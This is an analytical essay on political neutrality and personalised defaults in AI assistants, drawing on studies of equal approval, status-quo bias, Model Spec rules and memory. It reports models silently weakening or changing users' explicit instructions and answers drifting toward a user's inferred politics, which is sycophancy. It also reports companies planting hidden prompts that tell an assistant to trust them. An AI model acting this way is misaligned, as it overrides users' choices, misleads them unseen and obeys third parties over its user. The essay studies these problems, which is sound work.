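An assistant that avoids giving an opinion can still seem to give one, which is easy to overlook. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant replies, "The current allocation for K-12 education is 30%", it states only a fact, but the user may take it as approval of the figure.

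Uniform neutrality is the closest of the eight techniques to a single default. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and uniform neutrality is the only one that fails just one criterion, user control. Its fairness rating is generous, because the formal requirement is that replies stay about the same when details about the user change. An assistant that told everybody to vote for the same party would meet that requirement. Treating users alike therefore also needs a rule for what the reply contains.

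One option is to match the technique to the type of question by answering "Where can I vote?" directly, giving several views on matters of opinion and refusing harmful requests. When Fisher and colleagues tested models against such a scheme, GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as they wanted. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, which they wanted answered directly. Both models are long out of date, but a developer could make the same mistake today by using one technique for everything.

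### Choosing by equal approval

Stray proposes that the single reply to a controversial question should be the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. People can approve a reply they would not have chosen, as long as they agree that it fairly represents their view among others. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose neutrality policy aims for articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as accurate about their own views.

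Suppose a developer surveys supporters and opponents of votes at 16 about three draft answers. The figures are invented.

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A argues for votes at 16 and mentions the objections in a sentence | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| B gives each side a paragraph | 66% | 64% | 65% | 2 points |
| C says that the question is complex and people disagree | 35% | 35% | 35% | None |

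A developer who maximised average approval would choose A, although half the opponents reject it. One who only wanted the smallest gap would choose C, which two-thirds of both groups reject. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the proposal into a procedure that avoids both results:

1. Discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. B beats C with both sides, so C goes. A and B stay, because each is the more popular with one side. Economists call the answers that survive this step the Pareto frontier.
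2. Among those that remain, choose the answer with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores. That is B.

Averaging also depends on group size. If supporters make up 80% of users, average approval across all users is 82% for A and about 66% for B, so averaging favours the majority's answer even more strongly. Equal approval still gives B, because it ignores the size of each group.

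Strict equality can be wasteful, though. Suppose a fourth draft wins 90% of supporters and 63% of opponents. It pleases far more supporters than B and one percentage point fewer opponents, yet the rule still picks B. Stray and colleagues also consider judging each answer by its less satisfied side, which gives B too. A sensible developer would probably tolerate a gap between the two sides when closing it means pleasing far fewer people overall.

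### How 7,434 people rated real answers

Stray and colleagues published a large test of the idea in May 2026. They chose 20 questions of value on which Americans are closely divided, including abortion, gun control, deportation and school vouchers. They assigned participants to sides on each issue by their answers to a standard survey question about it, not by their party. For each issue, they took ten Reddit posts, two at each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against, and edited them lightly into prompts.

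Five models answered all 200 prompts in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote three other answers to each prompt: one arguing the "for" side, one arguing the "against" side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs, which brought the total to 1,600 answers. The participants, all from the United States, came through the survey platform Prolific. On each of four issues, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing what had produced it, and rated seven statements such as "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). They gave 208,152 ratings in all.

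| Answer | Approval, more conservative side | Approval, more liberal side | Issues where it was the equal-approval choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
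| GPT 5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The balanced answers scored only about 0.06 lower with each side than answers that agreed with that side completely. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Abortion was among the hardest issues, and conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one on their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disliked seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

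Grok's nearly equal scores are misleading because its default answers leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion and a universal basic income, and conservative on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. Its answers reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue in 20. All the models' answers also scored lower when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged. A test of carefully worded survey questions would have missed this drop.

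The figures also show that the goals of equal approval and high average approval conflict less often than the voting-age example suggests. The balanced answers had the highest average across the two sides (0.685). The one-sided answers averaged about 0.61 because they lost more approval on one side than they gained on the other. On these numbers, a one-sided answer would have higher average approval among users than the balanced one only if more than about 78% of them were on its side.

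A score of 0.68 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.50) and "agree" (0.75), so people accepted the balanced answers without much enthusiasm. GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, and other models might do better or worse. About 19 people rated each answer, which is too few to pick the best single text, so the results only compare kinds of answers. The raters were also reading replies to other people's questions, and the person who wrote the angry Reddit post might have been harder to please.

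### Objections to equal approval

The method needs a list of sides. Stray suggests that three to five groups may be the practical limit, and that a position should count if many people hold it or it affects many people. Stray and colleagues offer a more exact rule from research on fair representation. If the list has room for *k* positions and the population is *n*, it should include the view of any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. With four positions, a group needs at least a quarter of the population.

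That rule works badly for the Falklands. Britain and Argentina have about 115 million people between them, so the 3,500 islanders' view would qualify only if the reply had room for some 33,000 positions. A developer could include it anyway because the islanders live there, but that would mean deciding that residents count for more than other people, which is close to Britain's argument.

Equal approval also ignores differences in power between the sides. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often a minority, which benefits from equal weight, and that people disagree about which side has more power. This reply addresses the concern for small groups, but less so for large groups with little power, such as black South Africans under apartheid, whose approval would have counted for no more than that of the white minority.

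A more basic problem is that people can approve of a wrong answer. For one example, Stray had a small model generate three answers on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, one leaning towards no, one leaning towards yes, and one giving arguments for both. Stray judged that the third was probably the right default. But that answer ended with the false claim that "genocide" is not a standard term in international law, although a 1948 convention defines it. Readers on both sides could easily have approved the answer without noticing the error.

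Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. This should catch errors that hurt one side, but it will not catch errors that neither side minds, and it may penalize a correct statement that one side refuses to believe. They tested only questions of value and left the effect on accuracy to future research. A safer version would check the facts first and use equal approval only to choose among accurate answers.

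Partisans may also reject fair answers, because people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Stray accepts this and supposes that the best available answer on Gaza might win only 20% approval from each side. If both sides are equally suspicious, approval of every answer falls, but the ranking of the answers can stay the same.

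Unequal distrust of AI would do more damage. Suppose a fair answer wins 70% approval from one side and 50% from the other, only because the second side distrusts AI. Equalising the scores would mean rewriting the answer in the second side's favour, and a group that learned this could gain by disapproving of everything. The scores of 0.68 and 0.69 for balanced answers show no such gap, but the participants had no reason to think that low ratings would benefit them. Campaigners would have a reason to think so if developers started to set defaults by equalising approval.

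### The middle of which country?

Surveying both sides of every question takes a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to aim for the political middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) announced that most leading models already end up there in Sweden, but the underlying study supports a weaker conclusion.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write in Swedish about 107 proposals shortly before the September 2026 election. The proposals ranged from protecting more forest to leaving NATO, and the 77 writing tasks included speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts. Each pairing of proposal and task came in three versions (neutral, for and against), which produced 148,302 responses across the six models. Another model then scored each text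 from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The planned check of these scores by human coders is not complete.

On the 97 proposals for which the researchers knew every party's position, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52 points. No difference between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's conservative party.

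These distances cannot show whether a model shares the Social Democrats' views or has taken no side. The researchers scored every party position as 1 or 2 points for or against, never as zero. A model that wrote only balanced text would score zero throughout, so it would be between 1 and 2 points from every party and nearest to the one with the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall in that range.

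An average can also hide one-sided texts. When asked about a third legal gender in the neutral wording, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 that were balanced, and refused three times. Its average score of −0.46 looks like mild opposition, but a user would most likely have got a text that argued clearly for or against.

The models responded differently to neutrally worded prompts. Most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's gave only supporting arguments on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The wording may partly explain this, since one "neutral" prompt asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. When explicitly asked to argue against a proposal, all six models did so at least 97% of the time.

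The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues borrowed their method from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026). The American version found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that similar text looks central in Sweden because Swedish politics is further left. A worldwide default set at Sweden's centre would therefore strike many Americans as left-wing. Some questions also have no midpoint, such as whether Sweden should leave NATO.

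### Existing policy as a neutral point

An assistant could instead treat the policy already in force as the neutral choice. Models seem to do this without being told to. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Wynes, Shah and Milardović wrote 24 dilemmas in which a policy helped the environment but harmed something else, or the reverse. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every version both as a new plan and as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 replies, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new.

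In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it. A tendency to answer "no" would produce the same two replies, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes such a tendency in other moral dilemmas. Whatever the reason, the advice depends on which policy is already in place.

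Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because change costs money, people plan around current rules, and an existing law may mean that somebody has already weighed the arguments. But a gap of 36 points looks much too large, because the two versions of each dilemma described the same trade-off. Choosing another assistant would not help much, since differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation.

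ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of this lean toward the status quo in advice on recipes or home heating. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to Norwegians than to Canadians, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. The chatbots' recommendations may have reflected an earlier status quo, much as their estimates of national values were several years out of date.

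Deferring to existing policy gives strange results as a default for all users. An assistant would defend the death penalty in Texas and its abolition in France, and it would reverse its position whenever the law changed. It can still start by stating the current law, which the user needs to know, but supporting that law is no more neutral than supporting a change to it.

### What developers and governments prescribe

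OpenAI's main rule on the subject is "Assume an objective point of view". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists it among the defaults in the first version of the Spec, alongside "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Stray argues that a model trained to leave opinions unchanged would have to hide or argue against any evidence strong enough to change them. This is a good reason to be wary of the second rule.

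Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises a later version of the spec, in which the objective viewpoint is a user-level rule. A companion rule lets users request arguments from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Under the 2025 wording of the objectivity rule, the assistant should give factual answers based on reliable sources and fairly describe the significant views on contested questions, but it should still say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

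OpenAI issued a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values that include honesty and human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which supports using defaults that people can see and change.

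Stray's criticism of objectivity applies to OpenAI's rule. A reply containing only true statements can still mislead by leaving out facts or treating minor ones as important. An assistant instructed to be objective still has to choose which facts about the Falklands to put in a short answer. The phrase "significant views" helps, but it raises the same question of who counts as a side.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer to equal approval. It says people across the political spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude should prefer neutral terms, give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and, like most professionals who deal with the public, avoid volunteering political opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should represent several perspectives. Operators can change these defaults, for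 example in a product for debating practice.

The word "rightly" in that standard means that approval won with a flattering or false answer would not count. It also means that a fair answer would not fail because of partisans who would dislike any fair answer. But somebody has to judge when approval is deserved, and a survey cannot settle that. Anthropic's standard is therefore harder to measure than Stray's, though probably closer to what users need.

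In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that sets standards for the language models federal agencies buy. It does not cover the other assistants a contractor sells, although Stray and colleagues describe it as a mandate for all government contractors. The models agencies buy must be truthful and prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

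As written, the ban on partisan judgements applies to both left and right. But the order's title and the only dogma it mentions both target ideas associated with the left. That makes it hard to read the order as neutral in aim, in Rawls's sense. A vendor could reasonably conclude that leaning right would carry less risk of losing the contract than leaning left.

In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on how to apply the order. Federal agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, collect vendor documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works, and have a way for users to report bad outputs. The memo sets no threshold for how far a model's answers may favour one side. GPT 5.4's default answers scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.72 with liberals, and a vendor with those results could not tell from the order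 or the memo whether its model was neutral enough to sell to agencies.

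## Defaults set by the user or inferred from the user

A single default will suit some people badly, however fair the rule behind it, so a developer can let the default vary by user. A user-set default is one the user chooses, for example by writing "use metric units" in the settings. An inferred default is one the system guesses from memory, location, language or past conversations. With either kind, two people can ask the same question and get different answers, but only a user who set the default knows why.

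### Four ways to follow the user

A history teacher in Madrid who grew up in Argentina might ask an assistant to help her prepare a lesson on the Falklands. The assistant can adapt its replies to her in four ways, each requiring less effort from her than the one before.

She can say what she wants in the conversation, either unprompted or because the assistant asked. If she types "use the Argentine names and start in 1833", the reply changes accordingly, but the next conversation starts afresh. This fails if she doesn't know there is anything to ask for, or if the model ignores her. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable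 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Someone who has stated a choice may therefore still get the model's preference, and will find out only by checking the draft.

She can also write a standing instruction, a short text that the product adds to every chat. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters on its free plan and 5,000 on paid ones, according to Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?* Every later reply follows the instruction until she edits it, even when it doesn't suit the request. For example, an instruction to use Argentine names, written for a lesson plan, would still apply months later when she asks for a letter to the British embassy.

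Memory features store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones without any deliberate effort by the user, so the assistant might write "Malvinas" because the user did in March. Claude's memory is on by default on every personal plan, as Vonk notes. Much of what these systems store is not really a preference. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the memories without being asked. A stored memory may be out of date, or may record a one-off request as a lasting wish. Third parties can also add memories. Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons, and some of these prompts contained instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

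An assistant can infer a default silently, without any stored statement from the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, points out that even with memory off, a model can often see a user's full name, rough location and usage data. From a Spanish surname and an address in Madrid, an assistant might guess that the teacher is Spanish and write the lesson with *vosotros*, for pupils who know the dispute only from the news. It would be right about the pupils, but she isn't Spanish. Because she never sees the guess, she can't correct it as easily as she could a setting.

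### When to make people choose

The simplest argument for user control is that users decide what the reply is for. A debating coach who wants only the Argentine case has a good reason and shouldn't have to justify it to a software company. Users also know things about themselves that survey averages can't show, such as whether a grandson shares his grandmother's religion. User control also leaves fewer choices for a handful of companies to make for everybody.

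That last argument has influenced OpenAI's rules. OpenAI (2025) explained that it puts as many instructions as possible at guideline level, where users can override them most easily, to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". In the October 2026 version of the rules, OpenAI goes further on style and personality, deliberately leaving many details to users' preferences.

Guessing can be better than asking. In *Deciding by Default* (2013) and *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, weighs the effort of deciding against the harm of ending up with the wrong thing, as in the earlier comparison between asking about a contract's jurisdiction and guessing it. His analysis applies to three ways of setting a default roughly as follows.

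| Approach | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | The question is technical or unfamiliar and one answer suits nearly all | People who differ get a poor fit |
| Active choice | People differ, and whoever would set the default knows little about them or has interests of its own | Effort, and mistakes by people who would rather not choose |
| Personalised default | People differ and good data can tell them apart | Privacy, and less reason to learn or reconsider |

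Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic, because many would happily leave the decision to someone else. He suggests "simplified active choosing", which means asking people whether they want to choose or would prefer the default. An assistant could offer to switch to another country's legal terms, for example, and keep the default if the user doesn't reply.

Units of measure fit the bottom row of the table well. People prefer different units, a phone's region setting predicts their preference accurately, and they learn little from being asked to choose. Political viewpoints fit it badly, and one of Sunstein's examples helps to explain why. He imagines a government that knows how citizens voted in the past and records the same vote for them next time unless they opt out. Sunstein objects even though the predictions might be very accurate, because voting is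 supposed to be an active choice, and people whose past votes carry forward have less reason to learn anything new or change their minds.

Defaults based on a user's predicted politics may affect what the user learns. If an assistant predicts that someone is conservative and leads with conservative arguments each time they ask about tax policy, the prediction may become more accurate partly because the assistant acted on it. Unlike a vote, though, a slanted reply leaves the user free to make up their own mind.

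### Most people keep the settings they are given

Settings help only the people who use them. In 2011, the usability researcher Jared Spool wrote that his firm had collected settings files from Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users assumed that Microsoft had a reason for this. In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeros, and zero meant off.

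An assistant's settings may do somewhat better, since people can change them by typing a sentence, but the default effect gives little reason to expect that most users will. A developer that offers a viewpoint setting still has to decide what to give users who don't change it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, more or less conceded this in August 2025 when he said, as CJR reports, that the product should have a "fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance" that users can push a long way, even to "super woke" if they want. (Researchers call a model that can adopt a requested viewpoint steerably pluralistic.) The hard part is defining that middle stance, and offering a setting doesn't help the developer do it.

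The developer also decides how much the assistant adapts when the user hasn't changed the settings. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personalised, starting with paying subscribers on the web. The change would also apply to users who had never asked for a more personal assistant.

When users pick a default from a menu, someone still has to choose the options. A setting that offers "left", "centre" and "right" has no obvious place for a Scottish nationalist or an Argentine Peronist, and it presents politics to everyone else as having three positions. An empty text box avoids this problem but mostly helps people who already know what they want to change.

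### ChatGPT before the midterms

The best evidence on how memory affects political answers is the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit from November 2026, whose main result was covered earlier in the discussion of emphasis. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension asked the questions from each person's own account. Most such audits send questions through a programming interface, where the model has no history with any user.

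Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology, feelings about each party and voting intention. The researchers never gave this information to ChatGPT, so if its answers leaned towards a user's party, it must have been using other information, most likely from earlier conversations.

The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. In one, the user named living costs as their top concern and asked which Senate candidate to support in Texas. Every question was asked four times from each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary slightly even when nothing has changed.

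Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw a user's four answers together in random order, without knowing which had used memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took the average gap between memory-on and memory-off scores and subtracted the average gap between scores in the same setting. Suppose one user's answers score −2 and −1 with memory on, and 0 both times with it off. The gap averages 1.5 points between settings and 0.5 within a setting, so memory accounts for one point.

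Across all participants, memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect was largest for news questions. The evidence for the shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party is much weaker (p < 0.05).

Individual answers could move much further. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off and, with memory on, an answer scored −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two outright recommendations, both in answers that used memory. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that nearly every answer moved a little or that about one in thirty moved three points, and the second would be more worrying.

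Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, as the Algorithms+Elections Project found.

Shifts towards the user's side may not all be flattery. If ChatGPT remembers that someone works in a steel mill, it may reasonably say more about steel tariffs, which could help one party's candidate. The audit's scores cannot separate this kind of relevance from flattery. They also measure slant but not its effect on votes.

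The researchers call the analysis preliminary and expect the numbers to change. It covers one product in one country, and people willing to install a research extension may not be typical users. Switching memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, because ChatGPT may still have the user's name and rough location. The comparison therefore measures only what memory adds, and the total effect of personalisation could be larger.

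### Telling a model who you are

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel that stated a randomly chosen user identity in the prompt. Models leaned less liberal when the prompt said the user was conservative. Because the identities were random, differences between what conservatives and other users ask about cannot explain the change.

People reveal their politics by stating an opinion or by mentioning an identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* separates the two by varying whether a prompt contains an identity label, a stated opinion, both or neither. A model that agrees with a stated opinion is at least responding to something the user believes. If it has only a label, it must assume what people with that label think before it can shift towards their view. For example, an assistant that knew only that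 a user was Catholic might soften its account of the case for abortion rights, although many American Catholics support legal abortion.

A stated view on one subject can also affect answers on another. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. Its answers followed the politics it had inferred. They also mostly assumed American views, although nobody had named a country, and one recommendation was going to church. When the researchers entered nothing, the answers most resembled those for the left-leaning user. A conservative who turns personalisation off may therefore get an answer closer to a liberal's than to a neutral one, so the unpersonalised answer may not be a fair point of comparison.

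*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used people's real conversations. Participants rated how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics matched their views, and how accurately it guessed their politics. They tended to call the guesses somewhat or very accurate. The study had only 38 participants, and the two models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, are old by now, but newer models are unlikely to be worse at guessing.

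These shifts probably share a cause in training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* explains that models learn to agree because the people who rate replies tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Users may reinforce this tendency. According to CJR, a paper in *Science* found that people rated flattering replies as higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. A developer that measures success by satisfaction could conclude from such ratings that its personalisation was working well.

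### OpenAI's rules for memory

In the *Model Spec* of 29 October 2026, OpenAI added a section on how its models should use memory, files, earlier conversations and other context. A model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but it "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It has to weigh the benefit of using a memory against the chance that the memory is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that the wrong audience will see it. For example, if a user once mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a draft message to her colleagues.

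Under the same section, a request made in one setting does not become a permanent preference unless the user says so. Models must also keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred. That would help the teacher in Madrid, whose use of "Malvinas" in one lesson plan does not show a preference for that name in other work.

When something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a less obvious case. A user who once said "don't let me order sweets on impulse" now asks for a lava cake. Placing the order would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give it too much weight, so the model should ask whether this is a deliberate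 exception or the user would like to wait a little.

Preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reasons that a model may consider what a person would want on reflection but must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The rule is also practical because people can read and correct their own instructions, whereas a model's guess about what they want is usually hidden. It also limits the harm from planted memories, since anything the user types should still override a recommendation that a company sneaks into an assistant's memory.

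The protection covers only instructions, and context alone can override a guideline-level default. That seems right for spelling or tone. But OpenAI's objectivity rule is at user level, so evidence that someone votes Republican should not be enough to change how the assistant describes a Senate race. The shifts in the Princeton audit were small, but they are hard to reconcile with this rule unless the users had at some point asked for a slant.

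A gap of that kind would not be surprising, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time in the company's tests against earlier versions of the document. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The examples of the pregnancy and the changed bank details fit that description. A harder example would be a user who has complained about immigration for a year and now asks, in neutral words, whether immigration lowers wages.

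### A short menu

Even if assistants followed these rules perfectly, some objections to personalised defaults would remain, including that people may end up with separate accounts of the same events. An average shift of 0.1 points is far from that, but the shift was largest on news questions. CJR also mentions interviews in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased. People who believe an answer is neutral have little reason to check whether it leans their way.

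Privacy problems are harder than others to solve by improving the model, because a system that adapts to someone's politics has to hold some evidence of them. In the study of stored ChatGPT memories, 28% of the memories contained information that European law classes as sensitive. Deleting this information may not work, since Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that systems sometimes brought back memories they had supposedly deleted.

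Another approach is to limit everyone, including the model, to a few approved options. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes this for robots that use language models and must decide whom to help first. Its example is a guide robot at a busy station that can serve only one person at a time. The station's operator approves a short list of rules, such as most urgent first, order of arrival, or priority for vulnerable people, and staff pick one at the start of a shift. When a tourist and a distressed person who has lost a wallet approach together, the robot helps the distressed person, tells the tourist that urgent needs come first, and promises to return. The tourist can challenge the decision and ask for a staff member, but can't change the rule.

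Ng rejects a silent default because any order of service favours somebody, so leaving it unannounced hides a choice of values. She also rejects open settings because people would have to negotiate under time pressure, and whoever pushed hardest might win. She has not tested her design, which she limits to robots sharing out scarce help.

Her reason for keeping the choice away from users mostly doesn't apply in a private chat, where the teacher in Madrid can pick the Argentine account without making anyone in London wait longer for theirs. It does apply when people share an assistant, as a class of pupils does, and in that case a school could reasonably choose one option for everyone. For a single user, the short list and the right to challenge a particular answer seem worth borrowing.

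A list of defaults for users to choose from would work better if it described the form of the reply rather than the reader's politics. The options might include a reply that gives both sides equal room, one that gives a single side's best case and is clearly labelled as such, and one that gives only the undisputed facts and current law. A teacher could choose the single-side reply for one lesson and equal room for the next without the system recording anything about her beliefs. This removes most of the stereotyping and some of the privacy problem. It also limits flattery, because every option has to be accurate and users get a one-sided reply only if they ask for one.

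The list would still constrain people. Someone who wants a Marxist reading of the 1982 war would not find it there and would have to ask for it, which is a minor inconvenience as long as the assistant then provides it. More seriously, whoever approves the options can leave one out, and users rarely notice the omission. A government that bought an assistant for its schools could approve three forms of reply that all put its own claim to the islands first.

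An assistant can infer spelling, units and forms of address without a list of approved options and let the user correct it, because mistakes are minor and easy to see. On contested political questions, the evidence instead supports ignoring guesses about the user's side, keeping the common default, and departing from it only on request. Users should also be able to challenge a reply they suspect is slanted, perhaps with a button that repeats the question without using their memory or profile. The Princeton researchers had to build a browser extension to make that comparison.

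## Giving several answers instead of one

An assistant can give several answers and let the user pick, instead of applying a common default or guessing what the user wants. Translation is the simplest case. The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor", because *o* can mean "he" or "she". A translator who writes "He is a doctor" adds a gender that the Turkish doesn't specify.

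### Two translations of one sentence

Google Translate used to pick one gender, and its picks followed stereotypes: doctors came out as "he" and nurses as "she". Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explains how Google began to show both versions of Turkish sentences. The system worked in three steps:

1. A classifier decided whether the Turkish was gender-neutral. A list of pronouns was not enough for this, because "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun and can still mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish requests were ambiguous in this way.
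2. The system translated each ambiguous sentence three times, once as feminine, once as masculine and once with no gender requested.
3. A final check compared the feminine and masculine versions. If they differed in anything except gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, the user got only the single default translation.

The last check was strict, so users saw both versions of only about 60% of the sentences that qualified. For the rest, they still got the old default.

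Google replaced this method in 2020. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a system that translates the sentence once, checks whether the result has a gender that the original lacked, and if so rewrites it with the other gender. To train the rewriter, engineers swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. They used a language model to resolve ambiguous swaps, since "her" can become "him" or "his". Google measured how often a translation specified a gender that the original left open. The first Turkish system had cut this by 60%, and the new one cut it by 95%. When the new system showed a pair of translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

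Showing both the feminine and masculine translations works because there are only two, each is a few words long, and each has a label. A user who knows the doctor can choose quickly, and one who doesn't can see that the Turkish doesn't specify gender. This soon becomes impractical for longer texts, because a passage that mentions *n* people of unstated gender has 2ⁿ versions, or 32 for five people. Google offers pairs only for single words and, in fewer languages, for short phrases and sentences.

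Showing two translations still involves choosing which two to show. "They are a doctor" would keep the ambiguity of the Turkish in a single sentence, though some readers would take it as a statement about the doctor's identity. Google's two translations don't include that option, and Johnson's 2018 post lists non-binary gender as future work.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Questions of value often have more than two answers, and no standard reference lists them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent people who disagree. In the paper's notation, *M* is the model, *x* is the question and *y* is an answer.

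A model has Overton pluralism if it sets out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If *R* contains every pairing of a question with a reasonable answer to it, the window for a question is

*W*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*},

and the model is Overton-pluralistic if *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). A single reply can achieve this by combining all the answers in the window, which makes it a pluralistic answer.

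A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer from any requested perspective in a permitted set and stay consistent with that perspective. The perspective might be a culture, a value or a school of thought.

A model has distributional pluralism if, over many replies, it gives each answer as often as some population *G* does:

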